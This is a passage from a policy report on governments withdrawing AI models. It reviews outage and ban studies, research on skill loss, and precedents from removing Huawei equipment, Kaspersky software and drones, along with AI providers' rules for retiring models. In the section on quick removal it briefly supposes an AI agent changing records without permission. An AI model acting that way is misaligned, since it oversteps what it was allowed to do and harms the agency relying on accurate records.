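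The ban affected office work too. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text to show that Italian financial analysts relied on AI less during the ban. The analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Forecasting involves reading documents and writing up a judgment, so it is closer to government analysis than programming is.

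### Outages and a voluntary withdrawal

Service outages are a cleaner test of losing AI than a ban, because they happen often and end within hours. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, matched a register of AI outages against the public record of the Ethereum blockchain, where operators of automated trading programs have to publish each new program. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, a third fewer operators than normal released a new program. The number was again a third below normal two days later, probably because the outage had also interrupted work on programs at an earlier stage. Releases were 23% above normal three days after the outage, although that rise could be chance. Over the four days, operators released about 15% less than usual.

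Programs already in operation kept trading at their normal rate throughout. An agency's exposure therefore depends on how it uses the model. Software that a model helped write will keep working after the model is removed, and the agency will only be slower to change it, whereas a process that sends every case to the model will stop at once.

Stock markets show a smaller effect. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% lower during them, according to Singapore Management University. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a 5.6% drop in trading by small investors. These figures are good evidence that people were using ChatGPT to trade, but weak evidence of harm, since an investor who waits an hour may lose nothing.

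However, Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. During outages, the agents kept most or all of the speed they had gained, apparently because they had learned from the assistant how to handle calls better. A tool that shows staff how to do the job may therefore leave them better off than before they had it, even if it is removed.

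In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go four working days without language models and keep a diary. Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take by hand. One rearranged her schedule and worked overtime. Others put tasks off until the four days were over or accepted lower quality; one graduate student stopped polishing English emails to a professor. Several avoided asking colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, though two who did ask found people more useful than the model. Participants also reported understanding their work better and feeling that it was more their own.

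Six of the ten were students, and all of them knew the tool was coming back. Postponing a task for four days is reasonable in that position, but an agency that lost a model for months would only build up a backlog. The lower standards are more worrying for government, because they would not show up in a count of finished cases.

### Whether skills fade

Much of the concern about lost skill rests on a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The study used past records from four Polish centres to compare how doctors performed without the software before and after it came into routine use. All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. HMP Global Learning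 Network reported that they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of unaided examinations afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means doctors identified about a fifth fewer patients with a growth.

The software may not have caused the whole decline. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before to 1,382 after, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could explain the decline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other objections. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths they have. Detection of advanced growths and the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with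 a real loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing removal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
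|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after removal than at the start. Six doctors found fewer polyps than before, five found more and two found about the same number. The researchers suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether.

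The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the software, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced ones were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the removal. The statistical margin is also wide enough to allow a fall of about 5 points in the experienced group, nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies are therefore compatible with either a modest loss of skill or a loss that disappears after some weeks of practice. The trial averaged results over months, so it could not show how doctors performed in the first few days, when an abrupt removal would do the most harm.

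In experiments with shorter tasks, people did worse within minutes of suddenly losing AI than people who had never had it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online volunteers fraction problems, let some volunteers use GPT-5, and then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, volunteers who had lost the AI solved 57%, compared with 74% for those who had never had it. Volunteers who had lost the AI also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% for the others.

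That experiment excluded people who had solved too few of the earlier problems, so weak participants with AI help could stay in while equally weak ones without it were excluded. Liu and colleagues ran it again with an unaided test at the start, and the gap narrowed. People who had used AI solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for those who had not, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Most of the gap came from people who had asked the AI for answers, who solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people with no AI. Participants chose how to use the tool, so this comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the lower score.

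Other experiments found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants worked on a business problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. The review *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes another experiment with no later loss of skill. It also describes a high-school mathematics trial in which unrestricted AI hurt students' later unaided work, while a version designed to guide them largely avoided the problem.

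How people use a tool probably explains much of the disagreement. Staff get practice when they read a model's reasoning and decide for themselves, but not when they copy its answers. Managers will find it hard to tell which staff are doing while the tool is working. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a puzzle study in which people later did worse alone than their scores with AI suggested. To find out how its staff would manage without a model, an agency has to test them without it.

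A caseworker with ten years' experience may be out of practice, but one who joined after the agency adopted AI may never have done the job by hand. One undergraduate in the Korean diary study said she would have refused to take part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Studies of experienced doctors cannot measure this problem, which will grow as long-serving staff leave.

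### Watching for the wrong mistakes

A replacement model ends the service gap but may bring a new kind of error. Georgetown researcher Lauren Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines. In March 2026 she told Scientific American that she worried about "a slightly heightened risk" of it early in the switch from Claude. Each model makes its own mistakes, and people who use one for months learn which answers to check. After a switch, they keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The magazine judged that power users would be most exposed, since they had built the most customised workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

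Replacing a model can make finished work worse even if the new model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the old model makes 50 mistakes in every 1,000 intelligence summaries, mostly wrong dates. Analysts have learned to check the dates, so they catch 40 and miss 10. The new model makes 40 mistakes, but most of them are failures to mention a source's doubts about its own information. Analysts who are still checking dates catch 10 and miss 30. Revalidating only the model would show an improvement. To find the problem, an agency would have to test the analysts and the model together, for example by planting known errors in summaries and counting how many the analysts catch.

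No published data from the Pentagon's switch confirm or refute Kahn's prediction. The opposite could happen, since some people distrust an unfamiliar tool and check it more carefully. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such distrust may be one reason the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI.

Emil Michael reported that Maven users preferred the replacements to Claude, but this does not resolve Kahn's concern, because people may check a tool less carefully when they like it. He also told reporters, including Vincent, that the models "each have different attributes depending on the mission". If analysts now choose between several models, they also have to learn the weaknesses of each.

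### Staff who keep using the banned tool

A ban does not stop people from using a model on their own phones. When Homeland Security blocked Claude at its firewall in March 2026, staff lost access on the office network but could still use private accounts at home. People in Italy probably worked around the ban there in the same way. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their equipment, so people may have used these tools mainly on private devices and home networks.

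Staff can be strongly tempted to use personal AI accounts for work. In September 2026, a US official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that they paid for Claude themselves and did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The times are one person's estimate, and Vincent did not report whether any government material went into the account.

There appears to be no public survey of how many officials kept using Claude privately after the ban. In a 2024 Microsoft survey cited by Oh and colleagues, three quarters of knowledge workers said they used AI at work. That figure includes tools their employers provided, so it doesn't measure how many people would break a rule to keep using AI.

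A ban can put data at greater risk if officials turn to private accounts. Unlike Claude Gov, a private account runs on a service that Anthropic controls, so an official who pastes in a case file gives the company information it could not have seen before. The agency has no record of what was shared, cannot delete it and may never find out. Other users could also see it if the service has a fault like the one that exposed ChatGPT users' chat titles in March 2023. The danger is mainly to sensitive but unclassified material, such as benefit claims, personnel files and draft contracts, because classified networks are separate from the internet.

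Unofficial use also hides the harm a removal causes. If output holds up after a ban, managers cannot easily tell whether staff are doing the work by hand or using AI through private accounts. They may conclude that the agency never needed the tool.

### Benefits, intelligence and emergency work

The studies of programmers apply only partly to benefits work. A programmer can postpone a release and catch up later, as Wu's trading operators seem to have partly done by the third day. A benefits office can also absorb an outage of a few hours, but over several weeks new claims keep arriving even when staff can't decide them, and many claimants need the money immediately. A 6% fall in output would leave the office in the earlier example 24 claims short each day, or 2,160 after 90 days. With fewer staff, the shortfall would be far larger, at 13,500 claims, so the Italian figures are a poor guide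 for an office that has already reduced its workforce.

Colonoscopy has more in common with some intelligence work than with benefits casework. An analyst scanning satellite images for a missile launcher, like a doctor looking for a polyp, is searching for something rare and gets no feedback after missing it. A benefits agency can learn of some errors when wrongly refused claimants appeal, but an intelligence agency may learn of a missed launcher only much later, so a loss of skill like the one in the Polish study could go unnoticed. The comparison is weaker for summarising reports, Claude's main job in the Iran war, because that depends more on reading and judgment than on spotting an object.

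The evidence is thinnest for emergency work. A dispatcher or flood-response team cannot put a task off for four days or make up for lost time on the third. Averages over weeks are also the wrong measure, because the damage depends on how people perform in the first hour without the tool. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after a withdrawal, but their volunteers were doing fractions, with no penalty for wrong answers. Trained responders have much stronger reasons to persist, so they would probably give up less often. They could still be slower, and no study here measured people working by hand under the time pressure of an emergency.

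## Lessons from banned telecom equipment, software and drones

Long before the ban on Claude, governments ordered agencies and companies to remove technology they no longer trusted. Some of those removals have gone on for years, and their costs and delays are much better documented than those of removing Claude. The largest is the US "rip and replace" program to remove Chinese equipment from rural phone networks. Six years after it became law, carriers had finished fewer than half of the projects.

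### Rip and replace in the United States

Huawei and ZTE are Chinese companies that make the radios, routers and switches in phone networks. Many small American carriers bought their equipment because it was cheap, and US officials came to fear that China could use it to spy on calls or shut networks down. In August 2018 Congress restricted the use of federal money to buy it. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which became law in March 2020, required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to repay carriers for removing, destroying and replacing the equipment they already had.

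The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026) and earlier FCC documents describe how a project runs:

1. The carrier applies with a removal plan, a timeline and an estimate of its costs.
2. The FCC approves the application and sets money aside for it.
3. The carrier has a year to send in its first invoices.
4. The first payment starts a one-year clock for finishing the work. The FCC does not repay costs that the carrier runs up after the deadline.
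5. Along the way, the carrier reports its progress every 90 days and its spending twice a year.
6. Within 10 days of the deadline, the carrier certifies that it has finished. It then has 120 days to send its remaining invoices and another 60 to account for its spending. Inspectors visit to check that the old equipment is gone.

In *Communications Networks Safety and Security*, Donovan (2024) told the Senate how the funding to replace banned telecom equipment had progressed. Tim Donovan heads the Competitive Carriers Association, a trade body whose members were waiting for the money, but his dates and sums come from the FCC. Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020, ten months before carriers could apply. By February 2022, 96 applicants had asked for $5.6 billion. The FCC's review cut this to $4.98 billion, which was still $3.08 billion more than Congress had provided.

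Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, told Congress why replacing the banned telecom equipment would cost more than budgeted. The law that funded the program had also made more carriers eligible, early estimates had left out covered costs, and prices had risen. Congress had in effect set the budget before anyone had a full list of the equipment to be removed.

The FCC divided the money among carriers with up to two million customers, and each got 39.5% of its approved costs. Carriers still had to finish the whole job within a year of their first payment, even though one with a $10 million project received only $3.95 million. In a May 2024 letter to Congress, the FCC (2024) reported that nearly 40% of participants could not finish without more money. By that autumn the figure was 50%, and the FCC had granted 139 extensions, 118 of them at least partly because of the shortfall.

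In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC raised the smaller carriers' funding to 100% of their approved costs and sent them all a first payment on 8 May 2025, so most had the same deadline of 8 May 2026. The one larger applicant, Level 3, got about 30% of its costs and has until May 2027. In September 2026 the FCC (2026) announced that it had repaid the loan, helped by a June auction of radio frequencies that raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

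The latest count, in the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), dated 15 June, shows that carriers had certified 53 of the 126 smaller-carrier projects (42%) as complete. Twelve had completed every step, including the final checks. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than a third of the estimated cost, though carriers can send invoices for months after they finish. The FCC reports to Congress every 180 days, so the next count is due in December 2026.

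The 42% figure probably understates the gain in security, because some of the carriers that hadn't finished had already removed all their Huawei and ZTE equipment and were waiting for the last of the replacement equipment.

### Why the work ran late

A shortage of money explains most of the delay before 2025, but most projects still missed the May 2026 deadline after carriers had had full funding for a year. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* reported that the FCC granted 26 extensions that month and said it expected to grant no more. The FCC granted four more in June (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*) and another four in September. NfinityLink, which received an extension in May, told the FCC that it would finish by September, but that month it received another extension, until March 2027.

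In the spring of 2026, 80 carriers sent the FCC progress reports. About 35% had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. That share may have risen partly because carriers without such trouble had finished and no longer had to report. About 15% were short of workers, 15% had lost time to bad weather, and 11% had problems with permits or site access.

The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the order granting the May extensions, gives the carriers' own explanations for their delays. Viaero Wireless, based in Colorado, was waiting for antennas and for power units that were scarce because AI data centres needed them too. It also could not find enough qualified tower crews. A crew cannot start until every part is on site, so one late part can disrupt the schedule for several towers. Northern Michigan University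 was waiting for steel to build its last three towers. Carriers get extra time only if they can show that the delay was not their fault, so they had good reason to emphasise outside causes. The FCC does check these claims, and it rejected two requests in March for lack of evidence.

Other delays came from network equipment rather than towers. Pine Telephone began installing a new core router in January 2026 and found that the model its supplier had specified did not work with its network. The FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) reports that Copper Valley Wireless in Alaska had removed all the banned equipment and finished its towers, but still needed to bring two gateways into service. This required three organisations to agree on a network addressing scheme and then test the connection together. The FCC gave the company four more months.

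Carriers also had to keep phones working during the change. Union Wireless, which had 418 towers, told the FCC it could not add another company's equipment to a running Huawei network, according to Light Reading's *We'll need a whole new network to get rid of Huawei*. It would have to build a complete second network, move its customers to it and then take down the first. Union expected to pay up to $110 million, more than three times the $34 million it had invested in Huawei equipment.

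Gogo, which provides internet service to aircraft from the ground, can't run its old and new networks at the same time. It has to test everything, including in flight, and get the aviation regulator's approval before switching the whole country over. In April 2026 it was still waiting for software that was many months late.

While funding was short, some carriers planned to remove equipment without replacing it. Donovan told the Senate that one carrier would lose 67% of its coverage area in Arizona, or more than 31,000 square miles. The people most affected would often be other companies' customers. Five carriers with fewer than 200,000 subscribers in total had connected more than 60 million people passing through in a year, including for emergency calls. Donovan was asking for money, which Congress approved that same month, so his forecasts were never tested. But he said in *Statement by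 CCA President & CEO Tim Donovan* that some carriers that were the only provider in their area had already shut down parts of their networks.

The slow ban also created a security problem. Carriers could no longer buy equipment or services from Huawei or ZTE, so they could not properly patch what they still had or ask the manufacturer to fix a fault. Equipment that the government considered dangerous therefore stayed in use for years and became easier for anyone to attack.

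### Britain's dated limits

Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. US sanctions prompted the decision by cutting Huawei off from American chip technology. British security officials had been inspecting Huawei's equipment for years and concluded that they could not vouch for products made with untested substitutes. Oliver Dowden, the responsible minister, told Parliament that the restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Operators had to bear the cost.

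In October 2022 the UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* made the policy a legal order to 35 operators, with a series of deadlines. The access network is the masts and cables that reach customers, and the core is the central equipment that routes their calls and data.

| From | Limit on Huawei equipment |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2022 | No new installations in 5G networks, except to maintain existing equipment |
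| 21 October 2022 | Operators must have given the government full details of what they use and plan to use |
| 28 January 2023 | None in mobile access networks serving sites significant to national security |
| 31 July 2023 | No more than 35% of any 5G access network |
| 31 October 2023 | No more than 35% of any full-fibre access network |
| 31 December 2023 | None in core functions |
| 31 December 2025 | None in high-capacity links within and between core networks |
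| 31 December 2027 | None in 5G networks |

The government moved two of these dates while drafting the order. It had first proposed January 2023 for the core and July 2023 for full fibre, and its draft had already pushed the 35% cap back by six months. Philip Jansen, who ran BT, the former state telephone company, had warned of outages if removal went too fast, according to Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) accepted that a few operators faced this risk because of the pandemic and supply problems. The government kept the 2027 deadline and eight other interim dates.

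BT still missed the extended deadline for its core. By then it had moved over 99% of core traffic, including all 4G and 5G, according to Comms Business' *BT misses deadline for Huawei removal*. ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline* reported that the rest was older 2G and 3G service. BT had met the summer limit on its radio network, and Three and Virgin Media had cleared their cores on time. The law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, or £100,000 a day while a breach continues, but there is no public sign that BT paid one. There is also no public list of breaches. When someone requested one in 2026, the regulator, Ofcom, replied that the science ministry would hold it (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

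Staged limits made it easy to see how serious BT's failure was. In the American count, a carrier that is 99% finished looks the same as one that has hardly started. The British order also let Huawei continue specialist maintenance that nobody else could do, provided operators monitored its remote access in real time. Operators could install emergency patches if they assessed the risks. These exceptions meant the equipment did not have to go unrepaired for years.

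Britain's progress without subsidies does not show that the American subsidies were unnecessary, because BT is a national company with millions of customers, while many of the American carriers serve a few thousand people across very large areas.

### Kaspersky, Ivanti, drones and DeepSeek

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and the department feared that Russia's government could exploit that access. Agencies had 30 days to look for the software, 60 to plan its removal and 90 to begin removing it. Several other companies sold antivirus software, so substitutes were easy to find. That November a department official told Congress that about 15% of the agencies that had replied had found Kaspersky products.

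The order worked on that timetable partly because it didn't cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which was the hardest to remove. Congress then passed a ban, effective October 2018, on all products containing the company's work. In May 2018 officials told the Daily Beast that complying would take much longer, because the code ran inside other manufacturers' network equipment and Congress had not provided money to replace it.

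The American company Ivanti makes devices that let staff connect to an office network from outside. In January 2024 hackers were using newly found flaws in them to break into organisations around the world. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first told federal agencies to apply a temporary fix. When the attackers found ways around it, CISA gave agencies about 48 hours, from 31 January to the end of 2 February, to disconnect the devices. The order allowed agencies to reconnect a device after wiping it, installing a corrected version and replacing its passwords and security certificates, so many needed no new product. CISA was also a victim and took two of its own systems offline.

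The Interior Department, which manages about a fifth of the land in the United States, grounded its fleet of more than 800 drones in October 2019 because nearly all were Chinese-made or had Chinese parts. The department exempted emergencies such as wildfires and search and rescue, but the exemption did little for fire prevention. According to an internal memo that the Financial Times reported in 2020, the department had been unable to buy 17 drone systems for starting controlled burns, which clear vegetation before it can feed a wildfire. This left it with 28% of the systems it would otherwise have had, and crews had to do the work from helicopters and planes, which is more dangerous.

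An emergency exemption for an AI model could fail in the same way. The Pentagon allowed exemptions for mission-critical uses of Claude, but staff prepare for emergencies in routine work that would not qualify. A later drone restriction was easier to obey because it did not ground drones that agencies already owned. In December 2025, the FCC banned imports of new Chinese models (Deng, 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*).

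DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its chatbot became popular within days. By mid-February Taiwan, Australia, several South Korean ministries, Texas and New York had barred it from government devices. These bans caused almost no disruption, because few officials had had time to build anything on the chatbot and those who had could switch to one of its many rivals. But the bans mainly targeted DeepSeek's own app and website. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, which let other companies build products on them, and in February the American search company Perplexity released its own retrained version. Blocking DeepSeek's website does not help an agency detect such a model inside a supplier's software.

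### The cases compared

| Case | Depth of dependence | Notice | Government funding | Substitute available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE, US | Whole networks, often the only one in the area | One year from first payment, then extensions | $1.9 billion, then another $3.08 billion | Yes, but slow to arrive and install | 42% of projects complete by June 2026 |
| Huawei, UK | Large share of mobile and fibre networks | Over seven years, with interim limits | None | Yes, from Ericsson and Nokia | BT missed the core deadline with under 1% of traffic left. The last deadline is December 2027 |
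| Kaspersky, US agencies | Antivirus, plus code inside other products | 90 days to begin | None | Yes, for antivirus | Quick for antivirus, slow for code inside other products |
| Ivanti, US agencies | Remote access to office networks | 48 hours | None | Often the same device, rebuilt | Disconnected, with a set route back |
| Interior Department drones | Mapping, surveys and fire work | None | None | Few at first | Emergency flights continued, but fire prevention suffered |
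| DeepSeek, several governments | Almost none | None or a few days | None needed | Yes, many | Little disruption |
| Claude, GSA | One chat tool among several | None | None known | Yes | Access back after about five weeks |
| Claude, Pentagon | Built into Maven and other systems | Six months, later about seven | No published figure | None on classified networks at first | Gone by 5 October 2026 |

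The length of notice alone does not predict how well a removal goes. DeepSeek users had almost no notice and lost little, while American carriers had years and still ran late. In the painless cases, a substitute was ready and users did not depend heavily on the banned product. The table can't show which of these two factors matters more, because it has only eight cases and Ivanti's route back into use was unlike anything in the others.

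### How far the comparison with AI holds

The telecom cases are a poor guide to how long it takes to replace an AI system. Replacing a model does not require steel, tower crews or good weather, and Maven appears to have changed models in about three months. But an agency that has to run the new model on its own computers may still face delays, because it would need the same scarce equipment that held up Viaero.

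These cases are a better guide to what goes wrong at the end of a project. The problems with Pine's incompatible router and Copper Valley's gateways resemble those an agency has when a new model does not work with its existing tools. BT's last 1% was old equipment that the company already planned to retire, and its age made it the slowest to move. The Pentagon has not described the last 10% of its Claude work, but small, old or unusual systems are the most likely candidates.

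AI models also change much faster than network equipment, which helps a government that allows some time for the switch. The Pentagon went from relying on Claude alone in February 2026 to agreements with seven other companies by May. By contrast, a telecom carrier that waited five years for money still faced much the same job, at higher prices. But faster change also makes a long phase-out less useful. If models were replaced every year, as Verint's are, a seven-year phase-out like Britain's would outlast several generations, and any comparison an agency made between the old model and its substitute would be out of date long before the deadline.

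Finding every copy of an AI system is harder than finding banned telecom equipment. A phone mast has an address and its equipment has serial numbers, so the British government could demand a full list within a week. Even so, Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reported that one American provider could not confirm it had properly destroyed its banned equipment and agreed to pay $11,000. Donovan told the Senate that carriers may also know little about the chips and modules inside the products they buy. Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components* describes a plan to ban those parts as well.

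An AI model inside a supplier's product has no casing or serial number, and the supplier may replace the model without telling the customer. A ban on components is the nearest equivalent to the Pentagon's instruction that contractors stop using Claude in any of their military work. The Kaspersky case suggests that removing models from suppliers' products will be the slowest part of an AI ban, and that governments will be tempted to declare success before they finish it.

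AI removal is easier to undo than telecom equipment removal in one respect. American carriers have to destroy their old equipment, so a court ruling or a change of policy could not bring it back. GSA restored Claude by turning it on again. If the order allows, an agency that must stop using a deployed copy of a model could store it securely, at very little cost, until any legal challenge is over.

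The cases also differ in who paid. Congress eventually covered the smaller carriers' approved costs in full because it saw them as acting for national security at the government's request. Military contractors that removed Claude had a similar claim, but there is no public sign that the government set up a fund for them. The telecom experience suggests that the contractors with the least money will cut service or fall behind, especially if they have few other customers to help cover the cost.

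### The case for removing a system quickly

The strongest reason to remove a system quickly is an attack already under way. In the Ivanti case, waiting for a smooth transition would have given intruders more time to steal passwords and spread to other systems. Staff who couldn't log in from home lost some work, but they could go to the office. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that is changing records without permission, even if the agency has no replacement for it.

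Supporters of quick removal can also point to the risks of a long phase-out. The American carriers ran equipment that they could not patch, some of it near military bases. In 2024 Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into several of the largest US carriers, which have far more security staff than a rural company. Donovan used the attack to argue that the rural networks were in greater danger. Long deadlines also tend to be extended, as the FCC's were.

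Dependence also grows if nobody acts. The British government estimated that Huawei had 44% of the country's full-fibre access market in 2019 and expected its share to grow. Banning DeepSeek cost little because governments acted within weeks. Banning a dangerous supplier late can cost billions, far more than banning a safe one early by mistake. That is some reason to act on weak evidence while few people use a product, but not once it is in daily use.

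Officials made different claims about the threat in each case. CISA knew that hackers were exploiting Ivanti devices. Britain had years of inspection reports finding serious flaws in Huawei's engineering, but it worried mainly about what China might do later. A possible future attack leaves time to build a substitute first. The Pentagon's claim about Claude also concerned a future risk, and the department kept using the model through months of war, which it probably would not have done if it believed an adversary already controlled the system. The supply chain laws let it exclude Anthropic without showing that any sabotage had occurred, so the legal finding is weak evidence of how fast the removal needed to be.

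Governments also have options between full use and none. They can stop new purchases at once, as Britain did with 5G equipment, without taking anything away from current users. They can remove the product first from the places where a failure would do the most damage, provided a substitute is ready there. They can also restrict the supplier, as Britain did by supervising Huawei's engineers. An agency that runs its own copy of a model could disconnect it from other systems while testing a replacement, but an agency using a hosted model can do little more than stop sending it sensitive material.

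## When software or a model reaches the end of support

An agency can lose a system because its vendor has moved on to a newer version, even if there has been no ban, dispute or security failure. Vendors usually publish the end-of-support date in advance, but agencies regularly miss it.

Support for ordinary software ends in stages. The vendor adds features and fixes faults for some years, then fixes only security flaws, and after a published date stops doing even that for free. Large customers can often buy security updates for a few more years. The software keeps working after support ends, which is the main reason agencies are late to replace it. The danger grows only as attackers find flaws that nobody will fix. Officials find it hard to justify spending this year's budget to prevent an attack that may never come, especially when an old payroll program or hospital scanner works only with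 the old version.

### Windows XP and the WannaCry attack

Microsoft ended support for Windows XP, released in 2001, on 8 April 2014, a date it had published years earlier. That month the British government paid about £5.5 million for one more year of updates to XP and two other old Microsoft products across the public sector, including the National Health Service (NHS). The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, still had XP on about 58,000 of its 110,000 Windows computers. It bought a year of support for under $500,000, while finishing the upgrade would cost about $30 million. In June 2015 the US Navy signed a $9.1 million support contract, with options that could raise the total to $30.8 million by 2017. An extension costs little in any one year, but the agency must still pay for the whole upgrade afterwards.

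Britain did not renew its central support deal for Windows XP in 2015, and some NHS computers still ran XP when WannaCry spread around the world on 12 May 2017. WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and displayed a ransom demand. It disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. By its own estimate, the NHS had to cancel about 19,000 appointments.

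The National Audit Office found that most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, not XP, which many people had blamed. Microsoft still supported Windows 7 and had issued a fix two months before the attack, but the trusts had not installed it. XP ran on about 5% of NHS computers, and researchers who tested WannaCry on it found that the machine usually crashed before it could infect others. XP computers were still exposed, because until the attack began Microsoft gave its fix for XP only to customers who paid for custom support. Renewing the British deal would have covered those computers but would not have helped most of the trusts, which could already get a free fix.

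### Windows 10 and the oldest federal systems

Free support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025. Organisations can buy up to three more years of security updates, at $61 per computer for the first year, $122 for the second and $244 for the third. For 10,000 computers that comes to $4.27 million, more than half of it in the last year, so the rising price gives customers a reason to leave. Many cannot simply move to Windows 11, because Microsoft supports it only on computers with a recent processor and a security chip.

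An agency can finish one upgrade just as it needs the next. In late 2025, Britain's environment department reported spending £312 million on modernising its technology, which included replacing 31,500 Windows 7 laptops with ones that ran Windows 10. Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025.

In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office named 11 old federal systems as most in need of modernisation. Eight used outdated programming languages, seven had known security weaknesses, and four relied on hardware or software that its maker no longer supported. Agencies can put off replacing such systems for decades because they hold working copies, but they have no copy of a hosted AI model.

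### How long AI companies keep a model

Microsoft supported Windows XP for more than 12 years. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the 2025 Claude models that Anthropic has retired or scheduled for retirement will have lasted 12 to 15 months from the date in each model's name. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, lasted 25 months. Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones.

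Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model on the platforms it operates. An older, undated version of its policy, *Model Deprecations*, promised six months. Anthropic gave six months' notice for Claude 2 in 2025 and two months' for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. When it retires a model, customers' fine-tuned versions of that model end too. On 14 October 2026 the company gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, although both appear to be generally available models. A customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

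Government customers often get their models through a cloud company, which sets its own retirement dates. In Azure Government, its cloud for US agencies, Microsoft normally retires a model 18 months after its commercial launch, even if the model reached the government cloud much later. Microsoft emails customers at least 60 days before the retirement. Customers can start testing the replacement about 90 days before the retirement in the commercial cloud, but only about 30 days before it in the government cloud. Since revalidation can take one reviewer six weeks for each kind of task, 30 days is enough only for an agency that has several reviewers and has already prepared its test cases.

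Microsoft does not grant extensions to individual customers, but it sometimes sets later dates for everyone. In May 2026, its government schedule kept GPT-4.1 available until October 2027, 30 months after the model's release.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives more notice. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, models launched before 7 September 2026 stay available for at least 12 months, and customers get at least six months' warning before removal. The model's developer can raise the price in the last three months or more of that period. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* lists the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this later stage as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, double the launch price. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a warning period of six months for most newer models and 45 days for the rest.

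Under both AWS policies, once the warning period starts, a customer that has not used the model for 15 days may lose access to it. An agency that keeps an old model as a fallback would have to send it some work every week or two to be sure of having it in an emergency.

Google's developer service has moved fastest. Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on 13 October 2026. On 1 December it announced that it would send all requests for Argon to a newer model from 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's release, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google's cloud platform for large organisations has a separate schedule.

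| Provider | Notice | Model lifetime | Government customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, own platforms | 60 days | 12 to 15 months for 2025 models | Cloud companies' dates apply if they buy through one |
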